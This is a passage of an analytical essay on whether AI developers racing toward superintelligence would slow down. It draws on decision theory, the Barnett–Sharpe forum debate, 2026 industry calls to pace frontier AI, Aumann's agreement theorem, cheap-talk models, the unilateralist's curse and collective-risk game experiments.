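Actors may also disagree about how much the future matters. Suppose winning is worth 1 now and a catastrophe would bring a loss of 9 in thirty years. Someone who discounts the future by 5% a year counts that loss as about 2.1 today, so her crossover risk rises from 10% to about 32%. AI Impacts expects this to matter in practice, because in many scenarios the harm comes decades after the decisions that caused it.

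Hopes of a much longer life can make even larger risks acceptable. In a 2026 paper, Nick Bostrom considers when to build superintelligence from the standpoint of people already alive, who will die of something else if they wait too long. Suppose a woman has 40 years left, a safe superintelligence would give her 1,000, and she counts every year equally. If the only alternative is never to build it, she should accept any risk of dying from it below 96%.

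The alternative may instead be to wait. Suppose waiting ten years would cut the risk from 20% to 10%. A thirty-year-old with a 2% chance of dying in the meantime has an 88% chance of reaching the long life if everyone waits and 80% if they don't, so she prefers to wait. An eighty-year-old with a 50% chance of dying in those ten years has only a 45% chance if everyone waits, so he wants the system built now, even though he and the thirty-year-old agree on all the facts.

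People who care about future generations have a stronger reason to wait. If humanity could last another million years, a delay of fifty years would use up 0.005% of that time. The delay would be worthwhile even if it cut the risk of extinction by only 0.01 percentage points.

The economist Charles Jones has modelled AI development as a trade-off between faster growth in living standards and a one-time risk of extinction. Matthew Barnett summarised the model in a comment on Sharpe's *What if we just…didn't build AGI?* (2025). In the model, progress should continue until the gain from a little more growth no longer outweighs the extra risk. That point depends on how much people value extra income once they are already rich.

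How people value extra wealth can change how much risk they accept. Suppose two people each value a year of life at six times what they consume in it, and AI would multiply their consumption by k if it didn't kill them. For the first person, a year would then be worth 6 + ln k, so she accepts any risk of death below ln k/(6 + ln k). The second person gains less from extra wealth. A year would be worth 7 − 1/k to him, which stays below 7 however rich he gets, so he accepts any risk below (1 − 1/k)/(7 − 1/k).

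| Consumption rises | Highest risk she accepts | Highest risk he accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 28% | 13% |
| 100 times | 43% | 14% |
| 10,000 times | 61% | 14% |

If they agreed that the risk was 20%, she would go ahead and he would stop. Watching how they handle small sums wouldn't reveal this difference, because they would value the first extra dollar equally. More intelligence wouldn't lead them to the same choice, because neither has made a mistake.

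### The argument on the Effective Altruism Forum

Nate Sharpe's essay argued that people should not build artificial general intelligence until they are far more confident that it would be safe. Sharpe thought everyone might privately agree that racing was madness while nobody wanted to be the one to urge caution. Barnett disputed this in his comment. Like Rohin Shah, he pointed out that an unsafe system would kill its makers too, and he added that the main benefits, such as higher incomes and earlier medical breakthroughs, would be widely shared. A laboratory weighing the risks and benefits to itself would therefore already be weighing much of what is at stake for society. If laboratories seem to be racing, he concluded, it is because they hold different views of the risks and benefits.

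One reply in the discussion was that a company counts only the risk it adds on top of its competitor's, while being slightly ahead rather than slightly behind could mean huge profits instead of bankruptcy. On this view, most leaders who expect to build such a system would like a year or two for safety testing as they got close, if competition allowed it. But most would not want a permanent ban, including some who put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more.

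Barnett accepted that competition leads companies to take more risk than they otherwise would, but he doubted that the effect was large enough to show that progress was too fast for society as a whole. He pointed out that other forces slow progress, such as tariffs, export controls and regulation, and that the officials responsible can take the credit while the whole world is worse off.

Barnett is right that an actor with equal shares of the gains and the losses has the same incentives as everyone else. But his own evidence suggests the shares are unequal. He mentions that the companies hold billions of dollars in equity, which a catastrophe would wipe out. Success would multiply its value, though, and most people own none of it.

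The two sides may also be answering different questions, because a company can be trapped into going too fast and still be willing to build. Suppose a safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 0 and a catastrophe −9. If either of two equal companies hurries, the risk of catastrophe is 3%. If both slow down, the risk is 1%, but the delay lowers the value of the outcome by 0.05 for each. A company that hurries while its rival slows down has a 90% chance of finishing first.

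| How fast to build | B slows down | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 0.36, 0.36 | −0.17, 0.60 |
| A hurries | 0.60, −0.17 | 0.22, 0.22 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both companies would sign an enforceable agreement to slow down. Neither would sign a permanent ban, which is worth 0, because even the race is worth 0.22 to them. An outsider who shares the danger but not the prize gets −0.27 from the race and −0.09 from the slower version, so he would prefer the ban. Freeing the companies from their trap would therefore help the outsider, but less than a ban would.

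Barnett proposed a test. If the laboratories really preferred collective restraint, they should be lobbying for slower progress internationally while moving as fast as they could in the meantime. He knew of no such lobbying in 2025.

Carl Shulman, who also commented on the essay, explained why someone might want an international agreement and still oppose stopping alone. He argued that if the United States slowed down without a deal, the race with China would become closer, leaving less time for safety work when it mattered most. He supports treaties that reduce nuclear arsenals, but he wouldn't want NATO to destroy its own weapons first. Another commenter objected that China might pause too, or might slow down because it had been copying American models. Shulman still thought the gap would most likely narrow.

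### What the companies asked for in 2026

In 2026 people at the laboratories began to ask for what Barnett had found missing. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They urged the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI research, and said that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Shivam's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* reports that Anthropic also supported the initiative as a company. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a trap, writing that "no individual actor is willing to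 stop unilaterally".

The statement didn't call for a pause, though, and not everyone who signed it wanted slower progress. The Decoder reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and called for slower improvement in AI models' capabilities. Under his plan, Anthropic would immediately give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, which it could do alone. Limits on the pace of progress would require agreement among companies in democratic countries, and later among governments. He thought that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk, about the same delay that the reply to Barnett had suggested leaders would want.

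Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed and promised to admit evaluators too. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Elon Musk also endorsed the call but said that research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support.

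The governments were less receptive. Alberto quotes President Trump as saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's *Global Times* as calling the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI development. Trump's remark fits either explanation, since he may want to win even if China would hold back, or may only fear that it wouldn't. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* attributes his refusal to that fear. His response to a credible offer of a verified mutual slowdown would help show which motive is stronger.

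### Why endorsements are weak evidence

These endorsements count somewhat against Barnett's prediction, but a willing company could also have made them to protect its reputation. Suppose a trapped company would endorse a slowdown with 90% probability and a willing one with 70% probability. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely should be only 56% confident that a company that endorsed a slowdown was trapped.

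A large sacrifice would be better evidence. If 30% of trapped companies would give up half their lead, but only 5% of willing ones would, then seeing a company do so should raise our confidence that it is trapped from 50% to 86%. Not seeing it should lower our confidence only to 42%, because most trapped companies wouldn't make the sacrifice either. A company that has said it can't stop alone is hard to blame for racing, but this also means we can learn little about what it would prefer from its conduct during the race.

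Anthropic also had other reasons to want a slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that the company was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei, its chief executive, made his proposal. A rule that slowed everyone equally would preserve its lead. Amodei also wanted to restrict China's access to advanced chips, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Support for slowing only a rival can't show that a company is trapped, since any racer would want that. Barnett's test requires a company to support limits on itself.

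The companies do have one good excuse for not agreeing to such limits among themselves. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, American courts could treat a pact to slow down as an illegal agreement between competitors to restrict output or innovation. Existing exemptions give only partial protection, so even companies that all wanted to slow down might need the government's help.

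On 30 November Amodei went further, announcing that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and its control over how the model behaves. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he called the delay substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic had also moved dozens of engineers to safety and security work, although smaller-scale research continued during the delay, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

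The size of the sacrifice is hard to judge. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic could check either the original date or the new one. The company had already told investors in October about a delay of more than a month, and it released new models in the weeks before its shares began trading. The share price rose by 15.9% on the day of the announcement, which could mean that investors didn't expect the delay to cost much, but Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the shares that day. Anthropic may have sacrificed more in an earlier decision. Amodei said that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up much of a lead of several months.

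Anthropic was also still speeding up. WPXI reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that it was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Barnett expected this of a company that wanted collective restraint but couldn't get it, but anyone would expect the same of a company that simply wanted to win.

By early December, no other company had made a comparable sacrifice in response. UA.News reports that hours after Amodei's announcement, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how far AI systems could exceed human intelligence. On 3 December six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, met American officials to discuss a voluntary accord they had signed. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists deadlines for hiring auditors, reviewing compliance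 and setting up internal controls, none of which limits how fast the companies may develop AI.

Amodei announced the delay in a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which also explains why he opposes stopping altogether. He wrote that a pause would be "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes it can be safe. His worry about authoritarian states would disappear if they stopped too, but his other two reasons would remain. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, therefore wanted him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included every relevant party, and presumed that he would not. If that is right, Amodei may be trapped into building faster than he would like, but he would choose to build even if nobody else were racing.

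## Would greater intelligence lead rivals to the same accurate view of the risk?

A shared danger can deter racers only if they agree it is large enough, but people who study existential risks disagree widely. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger and colleagues, 2023) describes a tournament in which the median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%. The median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record of predicting world events, put it at 0.38%. The participants argued for months and could earn money by persuading each other, but few changed their minds. If a catastrophe is 99 times as bad as winning is good, racing is worthwhile only when the risk is below 1%, so rivals with these two estimates would disagree about whether to race.

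### Why good reasoners should agree

The best theoretical reason to expect intelligent rivals to converge is a theorem from *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976). A person's *prior* is the probability she gives to something before she sees the evidence, and her *posterior* is the probability she gives to it afterwards. If two people have the same prior, and their posteriors are common knowledge between them, the posteriors must be equal, even if the two have seen quite different evidence.

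Suppose two laboratories, A and B, initially think a project is equally likely to be fatal or safe. Each privately runs its own test, which gives the right answer four times in five. A's result is alarming, so its estimate of the risk rises to 80%. B's result is reassuring, so its estimate falls to 20%. If they honestly announce these estimates, each can work out the other's result. The two results cancel out, and both laboratories return to 50%. If both had announced 80%, each would have learned of a second alarming result and moved to 94%, because each treats the other's estimate as evidence instead of averaging it with its own.

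To prove this, suppose it is common knowledge that A's estimate is p and B's is q, and consider all the situations that this common knowledge leaves open. A's estimate must be p in every one of them, since otherwise it wouldn't be common knowledge. The probability of catastrophe across all of them together must therefore also be p. By the same argument, it must be q. With a common prior there is only one such probability, so p equals q. John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis showed in 1982 that two people with a common prior will agree after a finite number of rounds if they keep telling each other their latest estimates.

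*HIA and X-risk part 1* gives a more psychological argument for convergence. It accepts that very clever people can deceive themselves, but argues that this gets harder as a danger becomes more concrete. Hardly anyone jumps off a roof sincerely believing they can fly. Understanding can make an abstract danger feel concrete, which is why people who know how HIV spreads recoil from a used needle even though they can't see the virus. The essay also argues that other people's opinions would matter. An AI researcher can now dismiss warnings from people who know less about AI than he does. He would find this harder if many people were obviously abler and better informed than he is, and nearly all of them gave the same warning.

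This argument assumes the danger is real and overwhelming. If the true risk were 1%, better understanding would also correct exaggerated fears, and some people who had held back might start racing.

Aumann's theorem also assumes that people start with the same prior. Good reasoning determines how people should revise their estimates, but it is disputed whether it also determines what their starting estimates should be. Someone who began at 1% instead of 50% would reach only 4% after seeing A's alarming result, and would need five such results in a row to pass 80%. Different priors matter less as evidence accumulates, but there may be very little evidence about a catastrophe that has never happened.

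Two people can also agree without being right. Suppose a reactor will explode only if two of its parts don't match, and two inspectors have each seen a different one. If each part is equally likely to be either of two types, both inspectors will put the chance of an explosion at 50%, whichever type they saw. They could exchange these estimates forever without learning anything. To find out whether the reactor is safe, they have to tell each other what they saw.

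### Warnings from people with something to gain

The theorem requires common knowledge of what the rivals believe, which may differ from what they say. *Strategic Information Transmission*, by the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel (1982), analyzes how much people can learn from *cheap talk*, statements that the speaker gives up nothing to make and that the listener can't check.

Suppose a regulator must decide how far to slow down the leading laboratory. The danger is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and the regulator wants the slowdown to match it. A lagging laboratory knows the true figure but wants a slowdown 10 points above it, to help it catch up. If the regulator believed every report, the lagging laboratory would report 50 when the danger was 40. If the regulator subtracted 10 from every report, the laboratory would add 20 instead, so the regulator cannot believe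 any precise report.

The laggard can still convey some information. In the most informative equilibrium, it says only whether the danger is below or above 30, and the regulator responds with a slowdown of 15 or 65, the middle of each range. When the danger is exactly 30, the laggard would like a slowdown of 40, which is 25 points from either response, so it is indifferent between them. It prefers 15 when the danger is lower and 65 when the danger is higher, so it has no reason to lie. If it wanted only 2 extra points of slowdown, its reports could distinguish five ranges. If it wanted 25 or more, the regulator would learn nothing from it.

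A leader who wants 10 points less slowdown than the danger justifies has the opposite problem and can say only whether the danger is below or above 70. The laggard's alarm is therefore vague, since it could mean anything above 30, and so is the leader's reassurance, which could mean anything below 70. Statements are more informative when they go against the speaker's interest. If the laggard admits that the danger is low, the danger must be under 30, and if the leader admits that it is high, it must be over 70.

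Real listeners may not even know which way a speaker is biased. A leading company might play down the danger to avoid regulation. But if a general slowdown would preserve its lead, as Karpf suspected in Anthropic's case, it might exaggerate the danger.

Everyone in Crawford and Sobel's model reasons well, and no one is fooled. The regulator learns less than the laggard knows because they want different things, so making both of them more intelligent wouldn't help. Consulting a second speaker might help. Vijay Krishna and John Morgan (2001), in *A Model of Expertise*, found that a listener always benefits from hearing two informed speakers in turn if they are biased in opposite directions. Evidence that the listener can check would help even more.

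### When it doesn't pay to know

People may have little reason to look for the truth even when it is freely available. If voters understand a danger, the whole country benefits from the better policies that result, but each voter has to put in all the time and effort of her own studying. Accurate belief is therefore a public good, and people tend to supply too little of it. The economist Anthony Downs made this argument about voters in 1957, and economists now call the result *rational ignorance*.

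A voter's incentive to study a risk can be tiny. Andrew Gelman, Nate Silver and Aaron Edlin estimated that an average American voter had about a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election. Suppose a voter would pay $1 million to get the right policy on a dangerous technology, and forty hours of reading would have a one-in-ten chance of switching her vote to the right side. The reading is then worth about a sixth of a cent to her. Greater intelligence might cut the reading to four hours, but the expected benefit would still be far too small to justify the time.

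Different values would change the answer much more. If she cared as much about each of 330 million Americans as about herself, the same reading would be worth about $550,000 to her.

In *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007), Bryan Caplan argued that voters can rationally indulge beliefs they find comforting or exciting. Holding a false belief about national policy does an individual voter almost no harm, because the policy will be the same whatever she believes, whereas a false belief that ice will hold can kill the person who walks on it.

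This applies much less to the few people whose decisions could cause or prevent a catastrophe. The head of a leading laboratory has a strong selfish reason to find out whether her project will kill her. But she depends on investors, employees and officials, most of whom can change very little on their own. If she concluded that the project had to stop, she might have to persuade people who have had little reason to study the risk.

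### Does skill protect people from wishful thinking?

People with power over a project often have a lot to gain from believing that it is safe. Upton Sinclair said that it is difficult to get a man to understand something when his salary depends on his not understanding it. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, from If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, suggests that people slightly more capable than Einstein might notice when they were rationalising and might stop being systematically overconfident in difficult new fields.

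Some well-known research seemed to show that ability makes the problem worse. In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, Dan Kahan and his colleagues gave about 1,100 Americans the results of an invented medical trial. Among patients who used a skin cream, 223 improved and 75 got worse, while among those who didn't, 107 improved and 21 got worse. The patients who used the cream did worse overall, since 75% of them improved, compared with 84% of the others. But the cream can look effective because the number who improved was higher among its users. Most participants got this wrong, though people who were good with numbers did better.

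Other participants saw the same kind of table, but labeled as a comparison of crime in cities that had and hadn't banned carrying concealed handguns. These participants did better when the correct answer suited their politics. The gap was about 25 percentage points among people who were worse with numbers and about 45 points among those who were better. Kahan and his colleagues concluded that skilled people had made the effort to calculate mainly when they disliked the obvious answer.

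The finding hasn't held up well. Emil Persson and his colleagues tried to replicate it in 2021, using an analysis plan they had published in advance, and failed. In 2023 Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large sample of Americans. Critics also point out that people may check a surprising result more carefully because it conflicts with what they already have reason to believe. In that case, the partisans' different prior beliefs would explain their disagreement, rather than wishful thinking.

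Surveys give somewhat better evidence that disagreement can increase with knowledge. Caitlin Drummond and Baruch Fischhoff (2017) found that Americans with more education and scientific knowledge were more divided along political or religious lines over climate change, evolution and stem cell research. They found little such division over nanotechnology or genetically modified food. Educated people may therefore not divide over a new danger until it becomes part of an existing political or religious dispute.

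None of this shows that ability makes people better or worse at facing unwelcome facts. Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich (2012) found that the tendency to see bias in others more readily than in oneself was no weaker among more able people. All these people were within the ordinary human range of ability, so someone far more intelligent might still do better.

### A disaster that leaves no record

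Most people learn where their judgement is poor by making mistakes and surviving them. If Anyone Builds It gives the example of the alchemists, who kept believing they were close to turning lead into gold. Their confidence did little harm to anyone else, and their failures helped later chemists do better, but nobody would be left to learn from a mistake that killed everyone.

Near misses and safe tests provide some evidence, but often not much. A technology that passed ten dangerous tests could still have had a 25% chance of failing each one, since at that risk it would pass all ten about one time in eighteen. And if a failure would kill everyone, survivors will see a record with no failures however large the risk was. Philosophers disagree about how much evidence such a record provides.

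Intelligence can sometimes make up for missing evidence. Einstein worked out general relativity from a few clues, long before satellite clocks confirmed it. *HIA and X-risk part 1* argues that greater intelligence should be especially useful for problems that allow only one attempt, because solving them depends more on this kind of theoretical foresight.

Excellent theorists can also all make the same mistake. In 1954 American weapons scientists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb to explode with a force of about 6 megatons. It exploded with about 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing. A similar error in their calculation about the atmosphere might have left them no chance to correct it.

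### The unilateralist's curse

Even if no one is selfish or dishonest, mistakes become more dangerous as more people can act on them. Suppose ten well-meaning laboratories could each start a project that would kill everyone, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so there is about a 65% chance that at least one goes ahead.

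Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg (2016) call this the *unilateralist's curse*. The most optimistic member decides for the whole group, and is often the one who has made the biggest mistake. With twenty laboratories, each with a 10% error rate, the chance of disaster rises to 88%. Even with only ten, each would have to cut its error rate to about 1% to bring the chance of disaster back down to 10%. As more actors become able to cause the catastrophe, their judgement therefore has to improve quickly just to keep the risk from rising.

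Pooling their judgements would be far more effective. If the ten laboratories agreed to follow a majority vote, disaster would require at least six of them to make the same mistake, and its probability would fall from 65% to about 0.015%. A single laboratory that knows what the others think can also avoid the curse by taking their judgements into account. Suppose the project had seemed equally likely to be safe or fatal beforehand, and each laboratory is right 90% of the time in either case. If one judges the project safe and the other nine judge it fatal, the odds are about 43 million to one that it is fatal, so a laboratory that understood this would be glad to stop.

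These calculations assume that the laboratories make their mistakes independently. *HIA and X-risk part 2* warns that the first generation of people with greatly increased intelligence might form a close community whose members make the same mistakes and check each other less. If all ten laboratories always made the same mistakes, the chance of disaster would be 10% instead of 65%, but a vote would no longer reduce it.

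Pooling works because the ten laboratories want the same thing and disagree only about the facts. It can't resolve a conflict of interest. With the payoffs in the earlier 5% example, two rivals could pool everything they knew, agree that the risk was exactly 5%, and still each have a selfish reason to race. They might not even reach an honest agreement, because a rival who wanted the other to stop would have a reason to exaggerate its estimate.

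### Does strategic judgement rise with intelligence?

To reach the same accurate view of the risk, rivals would have to notice which problems matter and see where their own work was leading. Skill at solving well-defined problems would not be enough. *HIA and X-risk part 2* considers whether human intelligence amplification (HIA), such as an increase of 30 to 50 IQ points, would improve this kind of judgement. It compares the worst case to a three-year-old who suddenly gained an adult's strength without an adult's self-control.

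The essay also lists reasons why extra intelligence might speed up dangerous research more than efforts to restrain it. A shortage of difficult new ideas holds back research, and cleverer people have more of these ideas. Regulation depends more on patient explanation, time for officials to absorb it, and changes in what people care about. The partial answer in Part 1 is that judgement and persuasion are also difficult mental tasks, so greater intelligence should improve them too.

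A reader of part 2 was more pessimistic. Assuming his own IQ was 145, he estimated that about 11 million people had a higher one. Almost none of them were trying to do anything about the danger from AI, even though it was now widely known. He concluded that strategic competence must be only weakly related to intelligence, or must not increase much with it. Amplifying intelligence would then do little to improve humanity's poor strategic judgement, and could create more and harder problems for it to deal with.

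Others thought 11 million was much too high because it assumed the whole world had the same average score as the rich countries on which the tests are based. Revised estimates ranged from about 1 million to 7.5 million. This makes little difference to the argument, since nearly all of these people would still be doing something else.

A more serious weakness is that we would have to compare how often very intelligent people and ordinary people work on the problem, and the reader gave only one of those rates. If one in ten thousand very intelligent people worked on it, compared with one in ten million ordinary people, intelligence would make someone a thousand times more likely to do so, even though almost no very intelligent people did. Inaction also doesn't necessarily show poor judgement. Some very intelligent people may have considered the danger and found it small, and others may have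 decided that they could do nothing about it or that they cared more about something else.

One person tentatively replied to the reader that amplifying intelligence would still be very valuable, but that people should also shape other traits, for instance through good parenting, and build a healthier intellectual culture. Another reader thought wisdom was easier to teach than intelligence but harder to increase biologically, and pointed out that nobody has a test for wisdom. If people can select only for what they can measure, they may get more intelligence without more wisdom.

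The disagreement is partly about which improvement to pursue first. Paul Christiano discussed this in a comment on Critch's 2021 post about how competition among many AI systems could end in disaster. He thought that better cooperation and better thinking both help people deal with their problems, but also bring future problems closer, since human activity causes most of them. On balance, he ranked better cooperation above giving people bigger brains, but below giving people and institutions more accurate beliefs. This was an informal judgement, and he gave no measurements to support it.

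Critch agreed with the ranking but tentatively added an exception for self-fulfilling beliefs. In a stag hunt, two governments might both hold back from racing because each overestimates how much the other trusts it. If each then learned of the other's doubts from a perfectly accurate report, both might decide to race.

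## What have groups done when they knew of a shared catastrophe?

Economists and psychologists have run many experiments that simulate a shared catastrophe, usually with climate change in mind. They give a group money and take it away from everyone if the group fails to cooperate. The players know the danger and the odds, so they start with a shared risk model, which real rivals may never reach.

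### A known chance of losing everything

In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008), Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues put students in groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, a student could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, everyone in the group kept the money they had left. If it fell short, they had a 90%, 50% or 10% chance of losing it all, depending on the group.

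| Chance of losing everything if the fund falls short | Each expects if everyone gives €20 | Each expects if nobody gives | Groups that reached €120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

The groups that faced a 10% risk could expect more money by ignoring the danger, so they weren't wrong to miss the target. At 50%, groups could expect the same amount on average whether or not they cooperated. Cooperation clearly paid only at 90%, and half the groups still missed the target.

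At 90%, the game is a kind of stag hunt. If the other five have given €100 between them, the sixth does much better to give €20 and keep €20 than to give nothing and have a one-in-ten chance of keeping €40. But she would prefer to give €10 and have somebody else give €30. The players all want to reach the target, but their interests conflict over who should pay. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, a later experiment, repeated the 90% version and then gave the players unequal sums, from €20 to €60. As its title suggests, the players with less money bore an unfair share of the cost.

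Letting the players talk first seems to help. In *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, Astrid Dannenberg and her colleagues used a similar game, but let the players propose a target and pledge contributions before they gave anything. The pledges were not binding, but every group that knew the target succeeded. Talking may not be the whole explanation, because these players were certain to lose 90% of their remaining money if they failed, rather than facing a 90% chance of losing all of it. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* (2020) also found that communication improved results, although it had no effect on the real free-riders.

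### Why it matters where the danger begins

The economist Scott Barrett (2013) argued in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that countries can coordinate to stay on the safe side of a catastrophic threshold if they know where it is and have enough to gain from avoiding it. If they don't know where it is, cooperation normally collapses.

Barrett and Dannenberg tested this with another game. Ten players have €31 each and can spend up to €11 of it on chips for the group. A player's first ten chips cost 10 cents each, and the next ten cost €1 each. Every player receives 5 cents for each chip that anyone in the group buys.

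Without a catastrophe, this game is a prisoner's dilemma. A cheap chip brings the group 50 cents, but the buyer pays 10 cents and gets back only 5. Barrett's 2012 LSE lecture slides use the same numbers in pounds. Each player ends up with £31 if nobody buys any chips, and with £35 if everyone buys all ten cheap chips.

Now suppose that every player loses €15 unless the group buys at least 150 chips. If everyone buys 15, each ends up with €32.50. If one player instead buys nothing, she saves €6 but causes the catastrophe and ends up with €22.75, so she has no reason to cheat. There is a second equilibrium in which nobody buys anything, because no one can reach 150 alone, and it leaves each player with €16. The catastrophe has turned the dilemma into a stag hunt, and the players only have to trust each other enough to choose the better equilibrium.

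The dilemma returns if the players are too unsure where the threshold is. Suppose it is equally likely to be anywhere in a range that is w chips wide. Within that range, each extra chip lowers the chance of catastrophe by 1/w, which is worth 15/w euros to the buyer. An expensive chip costs €1 and brings its buyer 5 cents, so it is worth buying only if

15/w ≥ 0.95, or w ≤ 15.8.

As with the added risk in a race, a player's incentive depends on how much her own choice changes the chance of disaster. Suppose the threshold is between 140 and 160, and everyone plans to buy 16 chips to be safe. A player who buys only 10 saves €6. She loses 30 cents in returns and accepts a 30% chance of losing €15, so she is €1.20 better off on average. But if all ten players do this, the group buys only 100 chips and the catastrophe is certain, whereas each player would have had €32 if they had all bought 16.

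In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014), 500 students in Germany played five versions of the game, with ten groups in each. The threshold averaged 150 in every version. Before buying, each player proposed a target for the group and pledged an individual amount.

| Threshold | Worth to its buyer of the risk one chip removes | Average bought by a group | Most bought by any group | Groups that avoided catastrophe |
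|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | – | 150.9 | 159 | 8 of 10 |
| 145–155 | €1.50 | 153.5 | 160 | 4 for certain, and 6 had a 30–80% chance |
| 140–160 | €0.75 | 117.4 | 139 | None |
| 135–165 | €0.50 | 112.9 | 130 | None |
| 100–200 | €0.15 | 77.2 | 107 | None for certain, and 1 had a 7% chance |

As the theory predicted, the results changed sharply when the range of possible thresholds widened from 10 chips to 20. When the threshold could be anywhere from 140 to 160 chips, even the most generous group bought only 139. The theory predicted that players would buy nothing, so they were less selfish than expected, but their spending did not prevent the catastrophe.

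The players also became less trustworthy. When they knew the threshold, 98% of them bought at least as many chips as they had pledged, compared with 18% in the 100–200 version. The average pledge was slightly higher in that version (15.8 chips against 14.7), but the average purchase was about half as large.

These students had answered questions to check that they understood the game and had played five practice rounds. In other experiments, misjudgement may be part of the problem. *On the Provision of Public Goods* (2015) describes earlier research in which people who were less certain about the size of a shared resource tended to overestimate it, and so took too much. Better reasoning could correct that mistake, but it wouldn't have helped Barrett and Dannenberg's groups, who were in a prisoner's dilemma.

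More information about the threshold would have rescued many of them, so knowledge can change which game people are in, but it has to be the right kind. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), an earlier experiment by the same two researchers, found that cooperation survived when players didn't know how much damage the catastrophe would do. A player who might lose either €10 or €20 has about as much reason to avoid the catastrophe as one who is sure to lose €15. Rivals may be able to cooperate without agreeing on exactly how bad a disaster would be, as long as they know what would cause it.

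People rarely know a new technology's threshold for catastrophe, or even the range it falls in. Dannenberg and her colleagues found that players cooperated least when they knew neither the threshold nor the probabilities of its possible values.

### Warnings that arrive late

Scientists might be able to reduce the uncertainty about a threshold as it gets closer. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested whether this would be soon enough for groups to avoid a catastrophe. They gave each member of a six-person group $40 and ten rounds in which to contribute. The group's contributions had to reach a threshold that could be anything from $0 to $240, and if they fell short, everyone lost 90% of the money they had left. Halfway through, some groups unexpectedly learned that the threshold was between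 $84 and $156, and others that it was between $108 and $132.

Only the narrower warning increased cooperation. It made catastrophe less likely, but not reliably. The incentives may explain why. Near the top of the narrow range, contributing another dollar lowers the risk by about 4 percentage points, which is worth about 68 cents to a player with $18 left. If players trusted each other but cared only about their own expected winnings, the group would stop contributing at roughly $125 and accept about a 30% chance of catastrophe. After the wider warning, the same players would stop at about $99, with a nearly 80% chance of catastrophe.

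Groups can also get stuck in a pattern that began early. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an experiment by Alessandro Tavoni and others in which a computer made three players contribute as much as possible for three rounds and the other three contribute nothing. When the players were free to choose, those who had contributed nothing, and were now richer, kept contributing much less. Groups did far better if they could exchange pledges, because the richer players could promise to make up the difference and the poorer ones were willing to believe them. Voting may also help. *Climate Negotiations in the Lab* found that players who took a non-binding vote that had to be unanimous often agreed on the best total and kept to it, even with an uncertain threshold and unequal costs. Groups that failed to agree did worse.

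All these players risked only small sums. Barrett and Dannenberg set aside €20 for each student so that nobody could leave with a loss. People who feared for their lives might be more careful, or they might panic. But the students had clear rules, accurate information about the odds and no voters or investors to satisfy, so governments could easily do worse.

### The ozone layer

People who think that understanding a shared danger is enough to produce cooperation often cite the ozone layer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet radiation. In 1985 British scientists reported that the layer over Antarctica was thinning badly every spring. Two years later, governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which required rich countries to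 halve their use of CFCs. They later tightened it to a complete phase-out, and every country in the United Nations has joined.

The United States had a strong reason to act even if nobody else did. In 1988 its Environmental Protection Agency estimated the costs and benefits of acting for Americans, and most of the benefits came from preventing deaths from skin cancer.

| Billions of 1985 dollars | Benefits | Costs | Net benefits |
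|---|---|---|---|
| The United States makes the cuts alone | 1,373 | 21 | 1,352 |
| Other countries also follow the protocol | 3,575 | 21 | 3,554 |

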